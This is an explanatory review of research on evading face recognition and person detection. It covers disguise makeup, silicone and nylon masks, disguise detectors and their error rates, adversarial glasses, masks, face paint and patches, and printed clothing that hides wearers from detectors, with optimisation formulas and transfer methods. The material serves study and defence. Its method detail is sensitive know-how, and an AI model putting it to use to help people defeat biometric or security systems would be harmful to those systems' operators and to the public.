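Drozdowski and colleagues based their evasion figures on photographs of artists who were imitating someone else, so evasion was a side effect. An artist who only wanted to avoid a match would have had far more freedom and might have done better. But even very heavy makeup can fail to prevent a match. In one example, both systems still recognised a person whose makeup covered the whole face and seemed to change the shape of the upper lip, and whose hair was a different colour and style.

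All these artists worked by eye. People have also designed makeup to stop early software from detecting a face at all. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) covers makeup that researchers compute to attack a particular model.

### Silicone masks

The one test of custom masks on commercial systems found them less effective for impersonation than makeup. For *Custom silicone Face Masks*, Ramachandra, Venkatesh and colleagues (2019) had a special-effects company make masks of eight real people at about $4,000 each. They photographed the masks with three phones and used FaceVACS and a Neurotechnology product to compare the pictures with the real people's faces. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the systems accepted between 3% and 28% of the masks, depending on the phone and the system. At 0.01% they accepted none but still recognised all the real people.

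The masks in this test sat on supports with artificial eyes instead of being worn, and a moving face might have made them look more or less convincing. The makeup figures also come from hand-picked images, while Ramachandra and colleagues counted every mask they had. The comparison is therefore unfair to masks, but it shows that an expensive copy of someone's face can still be a poor match for the original.

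There are few newer tests. Kang and colleagues made five masks, from a flat paper print to two close-fitting silicone ones, and filmed another person wearing them. They found that recent recognition networks were more vulnerable to some mask materials than to others. This test and the makeup study used systems that are now several years old, and NIST's results on ordinary photographs suggest that the leading products have improved a lot since then. It is unclear whether they have also become better at handling the work of a skilled makeup artist.

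### Why evasion should be easier

Noyes and Jenkins (2019), in *Deliberate disguise in face identification*, use hair dye to illustrate the asymmetry between hiding an identity and imitating one. A new colour makes someone look less like their usual self, but it helps them impersonate someone else only if it matches that person's hair.

The same argument applies to embeddings. In a 512-dimensional space, two random directions are nearly always within about 5 degrees of perpendicular, so a random change of appearance will hardly ever bring a person's embedding noticeably closer to that of a particular target.

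The difficulty depends on the distance to travel as well as the number of possible directions, and the threshold sets that distance. In the earlier example, the person's new photograph is about 46 degrees from their stored one. Suppose it is also about 90 degrees from a stranger's record. At a threshold of 0.35, which corresponds to about 70 degrees, the person has to move about 24 degrees to evade a match, in any direction that leads away from their own record. To impersonate the stranger, they have to move only about 20 degrees, but straight towards the stranger's record. If the owner raises the threshold to 0.5, or 60 degrees, evasion takes 14 degrees and impersonation takes 30.

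This suggests that evasion is easier than impersonation for people who can't control the direction of the change, while for people who can, the easier task depends on the threshold. The makeup results fit this. The artists could work towards a particular face, and at a false match rate of 1% they succeeded more often at impersonation than at evasion. Success rates were about equal at 0.1%, and evasion was far easier at stricter thresholds.

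### The same disguises shown to people and to a network

To test the asymmetry with ordinary people, Noyes and Jenkins recruited 26 models, mostly young researchers at the University of York. Each had three tasks: to look unlike their own work photograph, to look like a colleague who already resembled them, and to look like a randomly chosen colleague of the same sex. The models chose their own methods and could ask for props and makeup. The rules banned hats, scarves and masks because a passport officer would ask people to remove them. The best disguise in each category won £50.

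Observers then looked at 156 pairs of photographs, half of them with a disguise, and decided whether each pair showed one person or two.

- **Strangers, not warned about disguises.** For 30 students who did not know the models, evasion lowered accuracy by 35 percentage points and impersonation by 9. Choosing a target who looked similar made little difference.
- **Strangers, warned.** Another 30 students knew in advance that half the pairs involved a disguise. They did not do significantly better, and evasion still cost them 28 points.
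- **Friends and colleagues.** Thirty people who knew the models saw through the impersonations almost perfectly, with an accuracy of about 98%. Evasion still reduced their accuracy to 87%.

Familiarity helps because someone who knows a face has seen it look many different ways. Noyes and Jenkins also point out that the models could do little to change their eyes, noses and mouths, which people rely on to recognise a familiar face. Their hair was easier to change, and people rely heavily on hair when they don't know a face. Noyes stressed in a University of Huddersfield article that the disguises were simple and inexpensive and involved no makeup artists.

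Noyes, Parde and colleagues then tested a CNN on the same 156 pairs in *Seeing through disguise* (2021). They had trained it on about half a million photographs of more than 10,000 people, none of whom appeared in the pairs, and set the threshold to a false match rate of 0.1%. It judged every undisguised pair correctly and rejected every impersonation. On disguises meant to evade recognition it was no better than chance, so about half of them worked.

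The difference between evasion and impersonation was even larger for this network than for people. At the same nominal false match rate, amateurs succeeded at evasion about half the time and never at impersonation, while the professional artists succeeded at both in about 70% of attempts. The systems and photographs differed, but skill is the most plausible reason for most of the gap between amateurs and professionals in impersonation. Skill seems to matter much less for evasion, where wearing a wig and shaving off a beard can help a lot.

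The researchers also tried to make the network familiar with the models, using about 20 everyday photographs of each. Replacing the single stored embedding with the average of 20 raised accuracy on the evasion pairs to 65%. But the network made more mistakes on pairs of different people who looked alike, because the average matched a wider range of faces. A second method avoided most of these extra mistakes. For each model, the researchers trained a small classifier to separate that person's photographs from everybody else's. Accuracy on the evasion pairs reached 61% with 3 photographs and 72% with 20, and stayed high on the other pairs.

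A longer record of someone's appearance can therefore help against evasion, although friends of the models still did much better, at 87%. The effect also depends on how the system uses the extra images, since accuracy on bare faces fell when Petrelli and colleagues simply added video frames to their gallery.

### Detecting the disguise instead of the person

Face recognisers that are more accurate may also be easier to fool. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) reviews experiments in which systems accepted printed photographs and replayed videos more than 90% of the time, and notes that the systems with the best accuracy on genuine faces seemed more vulnerable. This makes sense, since a good photograph of someone contains the features that a good recogniser looks for. Rejecting such photographs requires presentation attack detection.

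*Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) summarises the cues that detectors use to spot fake faces. Paper, screens and silicone have a different fine texture from skin and reflect light differently. Copying a face can distort its colours or add blur and noise. Living skin changes colour slightly with each heartbeat, which software can measure in a video. Newer detectors are neural networks that learn their own cues from examples, and some train only on genuine faces and treat anything unusual as an attack.

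Many of these cues are weak against makeup, because the face underneath is alive, moves normally and has a pulse. Makeup changes only parts of the surface, and those parts vary from one disguise to the next.

A detector can make two kinds of mistake. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks it misses. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine faces it flags as attacks. As with matching, changing the threshold to lower one rate raises the other.

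The largest independent test, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), covers 82 algorithms from 45 developers. NIST ran them on about 20,000 attacks of nine types and 21,000 genuine presentations, mostly still images. It tested all 82 on detecting impersonation and 27 of them on detecting evasion as well. For each attack type, the table shows the share of attacks that the best algorithm missed when it wrongly flagged 1% of genuine presentations.

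| Attack type | Impersonation task | Evasion task |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph on paper or a screen | 0% | 0.9% |
| The same, with edges and hands out of view | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Protective face mask | not tested | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 2 | not tested | 12% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |
| Undisclosed type 5 | not tested | 0% |
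| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |
| Undisclosed type 9 | not tested | 5.2% |

These results come from different algorithms, so no buyer could get them all together. In NIST's announcement, Ngan said that some algorithms caught two or three types of attack but none caught them all. Adding the scores of four good algorithms worked better than using the best single one for every type of impersonation and most types of evasion. Many algorithms also did better with video than with a still image.

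Evasion was harder to detect even in the same images, since the 62% and the 13% for type 4 both come from the same 619 photographs. One reason may be that fewer developers entered the evasion task, so the best result came from a smaller pool of algorithms. But Ngan and colleagues also saw differences between the two functions of a single algorithm, and think developers aim each function at particular kinds of attack.

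NIST named only the types that several developers could detect well. Makeup is not among them, so either it is harder to detect or NIST did not test it. The results for silicone masks rest on just 207 images. The test covered only software that analyses an existing picture. Phones and gates can also use depth sensors or infrared light, or ask the user to blink, which might catch masks that a photograph would not reveal.

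### How well detection carries over to new disguises

Developers can train a detector only on disguises they know about, and small differences from the training data can greatly increase its errors. Ramachandra and colleagues trained a simple texture-based detector on photographs of their silicone masks. It made no errors on new photographs from the same phone. On photographs from the other phones, its equal error rate (the error rate when it is set to miss masks and wrongly flag real faces equally often) rose to between 25% and 41%. The detector had apparently learned much about the camera as well as the silicone.

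Newer detectors generalise better, but unevenly. Manasa and colleagues took five detectors trained on other datasets and tested them on stretchable nylon masks printed with another person's face. When people wore the masks, the equal error rate ranged from 2% for the best detector to 17% for the worst. The worst detector's results also varied greatly depending on which datasets it was trained on. Although this type of mask is new, it still replaces the texture of the entire face, which should make it easier to detect than a false nose and some shading.

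Taraghi, Aghaei and Ebrahimi Moghaddam (2026) address that harder case in *Generalized Disguise Makeup Presentation Attack Detection Using an Attention-Guided Patch-Based Framework*. They collected 853 photographs of 635 people in realistic disguises made with cosmetics, latex and silicone, and 719 photographs of undisguised people. Their detector first analyses the whole face with one network and calculates which regions most affected the result. Seven smaller networks then analyse the forehead, each eye, each cheek, the nose, and the mouth and chin. The system combines their results to decide whether the person is disguised, giving more weight to the regions that most affected the first result.

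Taraghi and colleagues' detector missed 6.8% of the disguises and flagged 11.1% of the genuine faces as disguised. An existing detector based on a vision transformer got about 14% of each group wrong. The researchers also tried a network built for face recognition in the first stage, but it did worse than a general-purpose one. They attribute this to recognition networks learning to group images by identity, which is a different task from noticing a disguise.

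The title calls the detector "generalized", but the tests support this only in part. None of the people in the test photographs appeared in the training photographs, so the detector works on new faces and new examples of disguise makeup. But the test disguises came from the same kinds of source as the training ones, largely the web and makeup artists' Instagram pages. Many of the genuine faces came from other collections, so differences in photographic style could have helped the detector tell the two apart. On a second, public dataset, SiW-Mv2, the detector made no errors on makeup for impersonation or concealment, but this test used only types of attack that it had trained on. Even so, it caught only 25% of the silicone masks when false alarms were limited to 1%. The researchers leave unknown types of attack to future work.

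Disguises can also cause failures before a detector runs. One common program for locating facial landmarks failed on 78 of the 853 disguised faces (9%), compared with 1% of the undisguised ones. A newer program located the landmarks on every face.

### Ordinary makeup and false alarms

Everyday makeup is a minor problem for face matching. In the study by Drozdowski and colleagues, it caused about 1% of genuine comparisons to fail at a false match rate of 0.1%, and about 7% at the strictest setting. Makeup is harder to handle in attack detection, because a photograph doesn't show why someone is wearing it. The SiW-Mv2 benchmark includes cosmetics as a type of attack, alongside masks and printed photographs, so a detector trained on it may score well by flagging people who are simply wearing makeup.

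When few people are in disguise, even a moderate false alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 10,000 people pass through a gate and 10 of them are in disguise. At the error rates Taraghi and colleagues report, the detector would catch about 9 of the 10 and also flag about 1,100 others, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be genuine. The researchers do not report how many of the wrongly flagged people were wearing ordinary makeup.

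Ngan and colleagues compared false alarms by race and sex and found no obvious trend across the algorithms. If false alarms fell mainly on people wearing makeup, women would probably get more of them, so this result is somewhat reassuring. It is only weak evidence, though, because the study did not compare people with and without makeup.

If a system has a stored photograph of the person someone claims to be, it can compare the new photograph with the stored one instead of judging the new one alone. Taraghi and colleagues mention a detector that works this way, trained on computer-generated makeup attacks. In principle, it could learn to tell differences caused by ordinary makeup from those that suggest a different face underneath. But this approach needs a claimed identity, so it suits a passport gate or a phone and does little to find someone in a crowd who is trying to evade recognition.

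## Do face patterns optimised against an algorithm work in real life?

Some face patterns optimised against an algorithm, which researchers call "adversarial" patterns, work in real life, but usually less well than in the digital tests that produce the highest success rates. Software measures how a recognition network responds to each change in the pattern and adjusts it accordingly, so the result can defeat recognition without hiding much of the face.

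### How software optimises a pattern

The software starts with an arbitrary pattern, edits it onto a photograph of a face and computes a score for how similar the result is to the person's stored photograph. It then calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the score would change with each adjustable part of the pattern, such as the colour of one pixel. The software shifts every part slightly in the direction that lowers the score, then recalculates and repeats. Developers train networks in much the same way, except that they adjust the network's weights instead of the image.

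A pattern optimised on one photograph may depend on the exact pixel values in it, and can stop working when the head turns or the light changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a remedy called expectation over transformations. The software optimises the average result over many possible viewing conditions instead of the result in one. For evading face recognition, the quantity to minimise is roughly the one that Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) used in *Adversarial Mask*:

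L(p) = E[ S( f( t(I, p) ), y ) ] + λ R(p)

- **p** is the pattern, the only thing that the software changes.
- **I** is a photograph of a person, and **y** is that person's stored embedding.
- **t** places the pattern on the face and then alters the picture at random, for instance by rotating, shrinking, darkening or blurring it.
- **f** is the network, which turns the altered picture into an embedding, and **S** is the cosine similarity between that embedding and y.
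- **E** is the average over photographs and random alterations. The software cannot try them all, so it draws a new random sample at each step.
- **R** is a penalty for patterns that a printer or camera would reproduce badly, and **λ** sets how much the penalty counts.

Suppose that one pattern lowers the similarity to 0.1 when the wearer faces the camera in good light, but only to 0.6 in dim light or with the head turned. Another lowers it to 0.3 in all three conditions. An optimiser that used only the first condition would choose the first pattern. One that used expectation over transformations would choose the second, because its average similarity is 0.30 and the first pattern's is 0.43. With a threshold of 0.35, the second pattern would evade recognition in all three conditions. For impersonation, y is the target's embedding and the software maximises the similarity.

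Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a model turtle with a surface pattern optimised to make a network classify it as a rifle. In 100 photographs taken from various angles, the network classified it as a rifle 82 times, as some other wrong object 16 times and as a turtle twice. Such a pattern is not guaranteed to work outside the range of conditions it was optimised for, and a wider range generally requires a more visible pattern.

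Calculating a gradient requires white-box access to some network, but software can also search by trial and error. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) repeatedly generated random additions to a pattern and kept whichever lowered the similarity score most. This took about 10,000 to 20,000 queries, which a commercial service might limit or charge for.

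### Glasses, masks and makeup

The best-known early example is a pair of glasses described in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016). Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues first changed all the pixels of a face by amounts too small to notice, and the edited photographs fooled the face-recognition network every time. But the average change was only 1.7 units of colour value per pixel, while printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9, so the changes would not have survived printing. The researchers therefore used strong colours and confined them to the frames of the glasses, which covered about 6.5% of the picture.

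Three of the researchers wore printed frames and evaded recognition in 80% to 100% of photographs, depending on the wearer and the network. Their six attempts at impersonation succeeded in 16% to 100% of photographs, but two of the six never succeeded when the networks used a decision threshold. Frames edited into photographs had worked against both networks every time, but one researcher's printed frames failed against one network in every photograph until the researcher switched to a larger pair.

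The conditions favoured the wearers. Sharif and colleagues had white-box access to networks that distinguished between only 10 or 143 people, and they took the photographs at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows. Their comparison photographs showed the wearers without glasses, so the effect of plain frames is unknown. Plain frames may have had some effect, because randomly coloured glasses edited into photographs evaded Face++, a commercial service, in several cases.

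Zolfi and colleagues did include such controls. They optimised a single pattern for all wearers and printed it on a fabric mask. Thirty people walked along a corridor several times, with and without masks, past a camera connected to the network used in the optimisation. The network recognised them in 75% of frames without a mask, 53% with a plain blue mask, 55% with a mask of random colours and 6% with the optimised mask.

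Masks printed with the lower half of another person's face brought the figure down to about 30%. False facial features therefore seem to hinder recognition more than a plain covering does, and the optimised patterns looked rather like the lower half of a man's face. The system reported an identification only after recognising someone in 7 out of 10 successive frames. Under this rule, 29 of the 30 people evaded identification when wearing the optimised mask, and no more than 5 did in any of the control masks.

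Makeup can also be optimised, at least loosely. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021), Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues used gradients from FaceNet to find the areas of each participant's face that mattered most for recognition. They added ordinary-looking makeup to those areas with photo-editing software until FaceNet no longer matched the person, and a makeup artist copied the result onto the real face. Twenty participants then walked past two cameras running ArcFace, a network the researchers had not used to design the makeup. ArcFace recognised them in 1.2% of frames when they wore the designed makeup, compared with 47.6% with no makeup and 33.7% with randomly placed makeup.

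The random makeup was about as strong as the optimised makeup or stronger, so the amount of makeup does not explain the difference. However, the low figure for bare faces suggests that recognition was already difficult in this corridor.

### Painted faces

*Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) tested face paint under conditions much less favourable to the wearer. The University of Luxembourg team wanted a pattern that would work for anyone and that people could paint by hand, for instance before a protest. They limited the search to stripes and chevrons (V shapes), which a few numbers can describe, and used gradient descent to adjust those numbers instead of individual pixels.

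The study used ten face recognition networks. Seven were CNNs, including two trained on computer-generated faces, and three were built on transformers. The researchers optimised patterns on four of the ten, with ten random starting points for each, and tested them in three stages.

For the simple overlays, software blended the patterns into photographs of 1,680 people, which made it practical to compare many patterns. Random patterns had almost no effect on six of the networks and lowered the average accuracy of the other four to between 0.84 and 0.93.

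Because an overlay looks like a transparent sheet on the face, the researchers asked ChatGPT's image generator to redraw 92 photographs of 32 people with the most promising patterns, as if somebody had painted them on. When the generator redrew photographs without a pattern, the networks still matched 98% to 100% of them, so redrawing alone did not prevent recognition. Two random patterns reduced mean accuracy to 88.0% and 85.6%. The best optimised pattern, a set of chevrons, reduced it to 26.2%, with individual networks ranging from 3.5% to 49.7%.

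Twenty volunteers of varied ethnic backgrounds posed bare-faced and with each of three patterns painted on their faces, in five head positions and at two distances. Those who normally wore glasses posed both with and without them. This produced 1,120 photographs. The researchers set each network's threshold using the unpainted photographs, then measured how often it matched two photographs as the same person.

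| Pattern | Mean accuracy, generated images | Mean accuracy, painted faces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| Random | 0.880 | 0.949 |
| Optimised stripes, restricted colours | 0.693 | 0.828 |
| Optimised chevrons, any colours | 0.262 | 0.802 |

The chevrons caused about 20% of comparisons to fail, compared with 74% in the generated images. A random pattern caused 5% to fail, so roughly a quarter of the chevrons' effect did not depend on optimisation. The patterns ranked in the same order in both tests, but the chevrons' lead over the stripes shrank from 43 percentage points to less than 3. A ranking based on generated images can therefore help to select a pattern for testing, but it is not a reliable guide to how well the pattern will work.

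### Why the paint did less than the simulation

Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that paint lowered the similarity scores considerably and moved the typical score towards the threshold, but many scores stayed above it. The scores started well above the threshold because the photographs were sharp and evenly lit, and the team took all of each person's pictures on the same day.

Suppose the match threshold is 0.35 and a pattern lowers every score by 0.30. The score for two good photographs from the same day might drop from 0.85 to 0.55, which is still a match. The score for two news photographs taken years apart might drop from 0.60 to 0.30, which is below the threshold. The pattern has the same effect on the network in both cases, but a test that counts only failures would make it look useless in the first and perfect in the second.

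This probably explains much of the difference between paint and the earlier corridor tests as well:

| Test | Bare face recognised | Unoptimised version | Optimised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, 30 people (Zolfi and colleagues) | 75% of frames | 53–55% | 5–6% |
| Makeup, 20 people (Guetta and colleagues) | 48% of frames | 34% | 1% |
| Paint, 20 people (Borsukiewicz and colleagues) | 99.5% of pairs | 95% | 80% |

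In the corridors, many scores were near or below the threshold before anyone put on a disguise. The designs also differed, as the makeup was specific to each person and the mask covered much more of the face than stripes do. The networks differed less than the results suggest. Both corridor tests used 100-layer CNNs trained with the ArcFace method, and a CNN of the same depth still recognised 95% of the pairs in chevron paint.

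The image generator may also have exaggerated the effect of paint. The same random pattern caused 12% of comparisons to fail on generated images and 5% on painted faces. The generator preserved identities when it had no pattern to draw, but it may have altered the face more when fitting one around the nose and cheeks. The two tests used different people and photographs, so any such distortion cannot be separated from the effect of image quality.

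A third possibility is that the patterns were not robust enough to changing conditions. Borsukiewicz and colleagues didn't use expectation over transformations, but they optimised each pattern over photographs of many people, which would have provided some variety of pose and lighting. They then checked whether slightly different colours, widths and angles would spoil the effect. For most networks, these variations changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, so small painting errors are unlikely to explain the gap. However, the check did not cover smudges, or stripes that bend around a turning head.

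Several volunteers said they could not unlock their phones with Face ID while wearing an optimised pattern. The researchers suggest this is because phones use strict thresholds for a match. They also expect paint to work better against searches of very large databases. Petrelli and colleagues' snoods became much more effective when 3,000 strangers were added to the gallery, but nobody has run that test with the optimised patterns.

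### Do transformers resist face paint better?

Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that vision transformers are significantly more robust than CNNs. The results for the painted chevrons support this, with a mean accuracy of 0.93 for the three transformers and 0.75 for the seven CNNs. But the CNNs include two versions of FaceNet, an older design, and the two networks trained on computer-generated faces, and these four had the lowest scores of the ten networks.

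Four of the networks learned from the same collection of real photographs, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Network | Type | Chevrons, generated | Chevrons, painted | Stripes, painted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IResNet18 | CNN, 18 layers | 0.168 | 0.972 | 0.967 |
| IResNet50 | CNN, 50 layers | 0.310 | 0.801 | 0.829 |
| IResNet100 | CNN, 100 layers | 0.117 | 0.950 | 0.955 |
| TransFace | Transformer | 0.497 | 0.907 | 0.912 |

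TransFace has a clear lead on generated images but comes third on painted faces. With the chevrons, the three CNNs average 0.908, almost the same as TransFace's 0.907. Size does not explain the order either, because the smallest CNN did best and the middle-sized one did worst.

The researchers optimised the chevrons on TransFace, so it faced a white-box attack while the CNNs faced a transferred one. That could have put TransFace at a disadvantage. But they optimised the stripes on IResNet50, and TransFace still did worse than the other two CNNs. With only 20 people and one trained copy of each network, gaps of a few percentage points may be due to chance. The painted faces provide little evidence that a transformer is safer than a good CNN trained on the same data. A later section compares the two on other kinds of change.

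In the table, IResNet100 was the third most vulnerable of the ten networks on generated images but the second most resistant on painted faces. This also casts doubt on the researchers' view that simulation generally ranks the networks correctly.

### Near-total failure in digital tests

Some published attacks reduce accuracy almost to zero. In *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026) trained a network to generate patches that prevent a system from finding the same person in images from other cameras. The patches cut mean average precision from 90% to 0.4% on the model used in training, and from 72% to 0.4% on another. A random patch reduced it only to 75% and 68% respectively.

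These figures are for person re-identification from images of the whole body, despite the word "facial" in the title. The study's main result on faces is that impersonation succeeded in 27% of attempts against FaceNet. Software pasted the patches into image files, with random distortions to imitate real conditions. Nobody wore them, and Claudel and colleagues leave physical use to future work.

The paper's results suggest two difficulties for anyone who tried this. Shrinking the patch to about a third of its size let the mean average precision recover to as much as 60%. A natural-looking patch, which would attract less attention, still reduced it to 5% on the model used in training, but only to 43% on the other model.

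The strongest recent result for impersonating a face is also digital. *Adv-TGD* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) used an image generator to redraw the identifying parts of a face in a photograph so that networks matched it to somebody else. Under black-box conditions, this succeeded in 85.9% of attempts on average across four networks. The method could protect a photograph posted online, but a street camera would record the person's unedited face.

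Proper face detection and alignment alone more than halved the success of one digital attack tested by Parlayıcı and colleagues, but not every attack weakens this much. Zolfi and colleagues attacked a network with a patterned face mask. The network recognised 0.4% of images when the mask was added digitally, and only 6% of frames when people wore the fabric version. The researchers had varied the mask's position, contrast and brightness while optimising the pattern, and a mask sits on the face in a fairly predictable way.

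### What decides transfer

A pattern optimised against one network can also fool others because networks trained for the same task come to rely on some of the same features. A pattern that disrupts those shared features should fool many networks, but one that exploits a peculiarity of a single network will not work on the rest.

A mask works better against networks similar to the one it was optimised on. One that Zolfi and colleagues optimised on a 100-layer network lowered the average similarity score to about 0.17 on a 50-layer version and 0.28 on an 18-layer one. The training method also matters. A mask optimised on a network trained with a method called MagFace lowered the average score to 0.07 on that network, but only to between 0.20 and 0.26 on networks trained with two other methods. All of these averages are below the 0.38 threshold that the researchers used in their corridor test,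 so even the masks that transferred less well would have fooled many systems.

A face recognition system's training data can matter separately from its architecture. *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition, treats knowledge of each as a different advantage for an attacker. Claudel and colleagues report almost perfect transfer between two different architectures, but both had learned from the same photographs in the same way. Transfer to a company's system, trained on private data, is likely to be harder.

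**Optimising on several networks at once** makes a pattern less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. The software averages the similarity over all the networks. Zolfi and colleagues report that a mask made this way worked well across the whole group, though on any single network it was no better than a mask optimised for that network alone.

**Restricting the search** can have a similar benefit. Software that can adjust only a few broad properties, rather than every pixel, has fewer ways to exploit one network's quirks and has to find changes that affect more general features. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, describes a method that optimises a printed 3D mask by adjusting a few numbers that set a face's shape and texture, and reports that this improves transfer to other networks. In the experiments by Kaznacheev and colleagues, removing one restriction on the pattern's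 design reduced the success rate on an unseen network from 86% to 58%.

Small search spaces can produce odd results, because gradient descent may settle on a mediocre pattern that no small change would improve. In the overlay test, one set of chevrons that Borsukiewicz and colleagues optimised on FaceNet reduced TransFace's accuracy to 0.364, while the best set optimised on TransFace itself reduced it to only 0.466, even though white-box attacks should in principle do best.

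A patch optimised on one network can seem to transfer to another when the second network is just easy to fool. Kaznacheev and colleagues optimised a forehead patch on ArcFace and also tested it on FaceNet, along with two unoptimised patches. The table gives the share of digitally edited photographs that evaded each network.

| Patch on the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 2% | 16% |
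| Another person's forehead | 6% | 68% |
| Optimised on ArcFace | 81% | 86% |

Optimisation accounts for nearly all of the effect on ArcFace, but most of the effect on FaceNet comes from using a strip of someone else's skin. Ten people then wore the printed patch in front of a camera. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%, so the patch appeared to work better on the network it was not designed for. The same people weren't tested with a plain patch or without a patch, so these results can't show how much of FaceNet's failure was due to transfer from ArcFace.

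Tests on commercial equipment are rare. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) optimised patterns on three open networks. Five volunteers then faced a commercial face recognition camera while holding a phone that displayed the patterns near their mouths. The camera failed to identify them correctly in 48% of trials with one version of the method and 56% with another. It still recognised people who held up a blank screen or a random pattern, though the paper gives no figures for this.

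They also tried Zolfi and colleagues' method on the same camera, again displaying the patterns on a phone. It succeeded in 28% of trials. The printed mask had let 29 of 30 people evade a network that the mask's designers could inspect. A phone covers less of the face than a mask, so the drop in success is not entirely due to poor transfer.

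## Can patterned clothing or camouflage hide a person or vehicle?

Clothing with an optimised pattern can hide a person from detection software. It works best a few metres from the camera, against a detector that the designer had full access to. Ordinary camouflage instead blends into the background, and researchers train separate software to find objects hidden this way.

### How a detector decides that somebody is there

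A detector gives each of many overlapping boxes across the image a confidence score between 0 and 1 for every type of object it is trained to detect, such as "person" or "car". It then discards the boxes that score below a threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually fit the same person, so most CNN-based detectors keep the one with the highest score and delete the others that overlap it.

Suppose that the two best boxes around somebody score 0.86 and 0.80, and that the threshold is 0.7. A pattern that lowers the scores to 0.65 and 0.60 leaves no box, so the system reports nobody there. The same pattern would fail at a threshold of 0.5. A pattern that lowered one score to 0.1 but left the other at 0.75 would also fail, because a single box is enough to reveal a person. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, therefore minimised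 the highest "person" score among the boxes that overlap the wearer. In simplified form, the quantity is:

L(p) = E[ max_j c_j( t(I, p) ) ] + λ R(p)

Here c_j is the "person" score of box j, and the other symbols mean the same as in the formula for face patterns. This formula contains no stored embedding because a detector does not compare the person with anybody, so one pattern can work for many wearers.

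Testers must also decide when a box counts as having found the person. They usually calculate the intersection over union, which is the area shared by the detector's box and the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover. A box around only the top half of a person scores 0.5. In many studies the score must be above 0.5, so an attack counts as successful even if the detector finds the wearer but draws the box badly.

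### Clothes that fold

In 2019, Thys and colleagues showed that people could evade detection by holding up a piece of cardboard with an optimised pattern. Xu and colleagues used the same method to make a pattern for a T-shirt. They tested it on YOLOv2, a 2017 member of a popular family of fast detectors, and it hid the moving wearer in only 18% of frames. The method had not allowed for the pattern changing shape as the wearer walked.

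To measure how cloth deforms, the researchers filmed people moving in a T-shirt printed with a checkerboard. Software located the corners of the squares and matched them between frames to track how the cloth moved. It then calculated a thin plate spline, a smooth warp that moves each corner to its new position and estimates the movement of the cloth in between. The optimiser applied such warps to the pattern at random, along with changes in size, brightness and blur, so the pattern had to work on creased cloth as well as flat cloth.

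For the physical test, the researchers recorded 24 new videos of two or three people walking, one of whom wore the patterned shirt. They also tested Faster R-CNN, an older and slower design that proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack succeeded.

| Method used to make the pattern | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, worn | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, worn |
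|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for cardboard | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| New method without the folding model | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| New method with the folding model | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

Both detectors used a threshold of 0.7. Xu and colleagues report in their appendix that, at that setting, the detectors found people in ordinary clothes more than 97% of the time, so general detector failures explain very little of the 57%. A busy print alone probably doesn't explain it either, since the cardboard method also produced one. But 0.7 is fairly high, and a lower threshold would have caught more of the wearers while producing more false alarms.

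The shirt worked well only within about 20 degrees of facing the camera and up to about 4 metres away. Success dropped sharply at 30 degrees, where part of the pattern was out of view. Beyond 7 metres, the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. The attack succeeded in 63% of frames when the wearer ran on the spot, but in only 32% when the wearer sat. Crowded backgrounds had less effect, and the shirt still worked in 54% of frames at a busy crossroads.

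A pattern that does better in digital tests can do worse when worn. When the researchers reduced the penalty for sharp detail, the pattern's success rate against YOLOv2 rose from 74% to 82% in digital tests but fell from 57% to 51% in physical tests. The camera probably blurred the details that the sharper pattern relied on.

The patterns transferred poorly between detectors. In digital tests, a pattern optimised on either YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN fooled the other only 10% to 13% of the time. A pattern optimised on both fooled YOLOv2 in 53% of frames and Faster R-CNN in 47%, but it was less effective against each than a pattern optimised on that detector alone.

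### Wearers who turn

A pattern on the chest disappears from view when the wearer turns away. Repeating it all over the clothes only partly solves this, because the camera may then see pieces of several copies but no complete one. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, measured this with average precision, a score that rewards a detector for finding people and penalises false boxes. They defined YOLOv2's score on unaltered images as 1. The complete 2019 patch lowered it to 0.35, but random pieces cut from a repeated version lowered it only to 0.83.

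Their alternative, AdvTexture, is a repeating texture in which every piece is meant to fool the detector. They trained a small CNN to generate textures, and optimised random pieces instead of one complete picture. A CNN applies the same filters at every position, so it can generate a larger texture with the same properties throughout. They then searched for a unit that could repeat without visible seams. Random pieces of the final texture lowered average precision to 0.36, almost as far as the complete patch did.

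Three people wore clothes made with the texture and turned slowly on the spot 2 metres from a camera, indoors and outdoors, giving 192 frames per garment. Hu and colleagues averaged the success rate over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. Against YOLOv2, a dress succeeded 89% of the time, a T-shirt 77% and a skirt 29%, compared with 9% for clothing in random colours. The clothing worked better when the camera could see more of the texture, so success was nearly 100% from the front and back but lower from the side.

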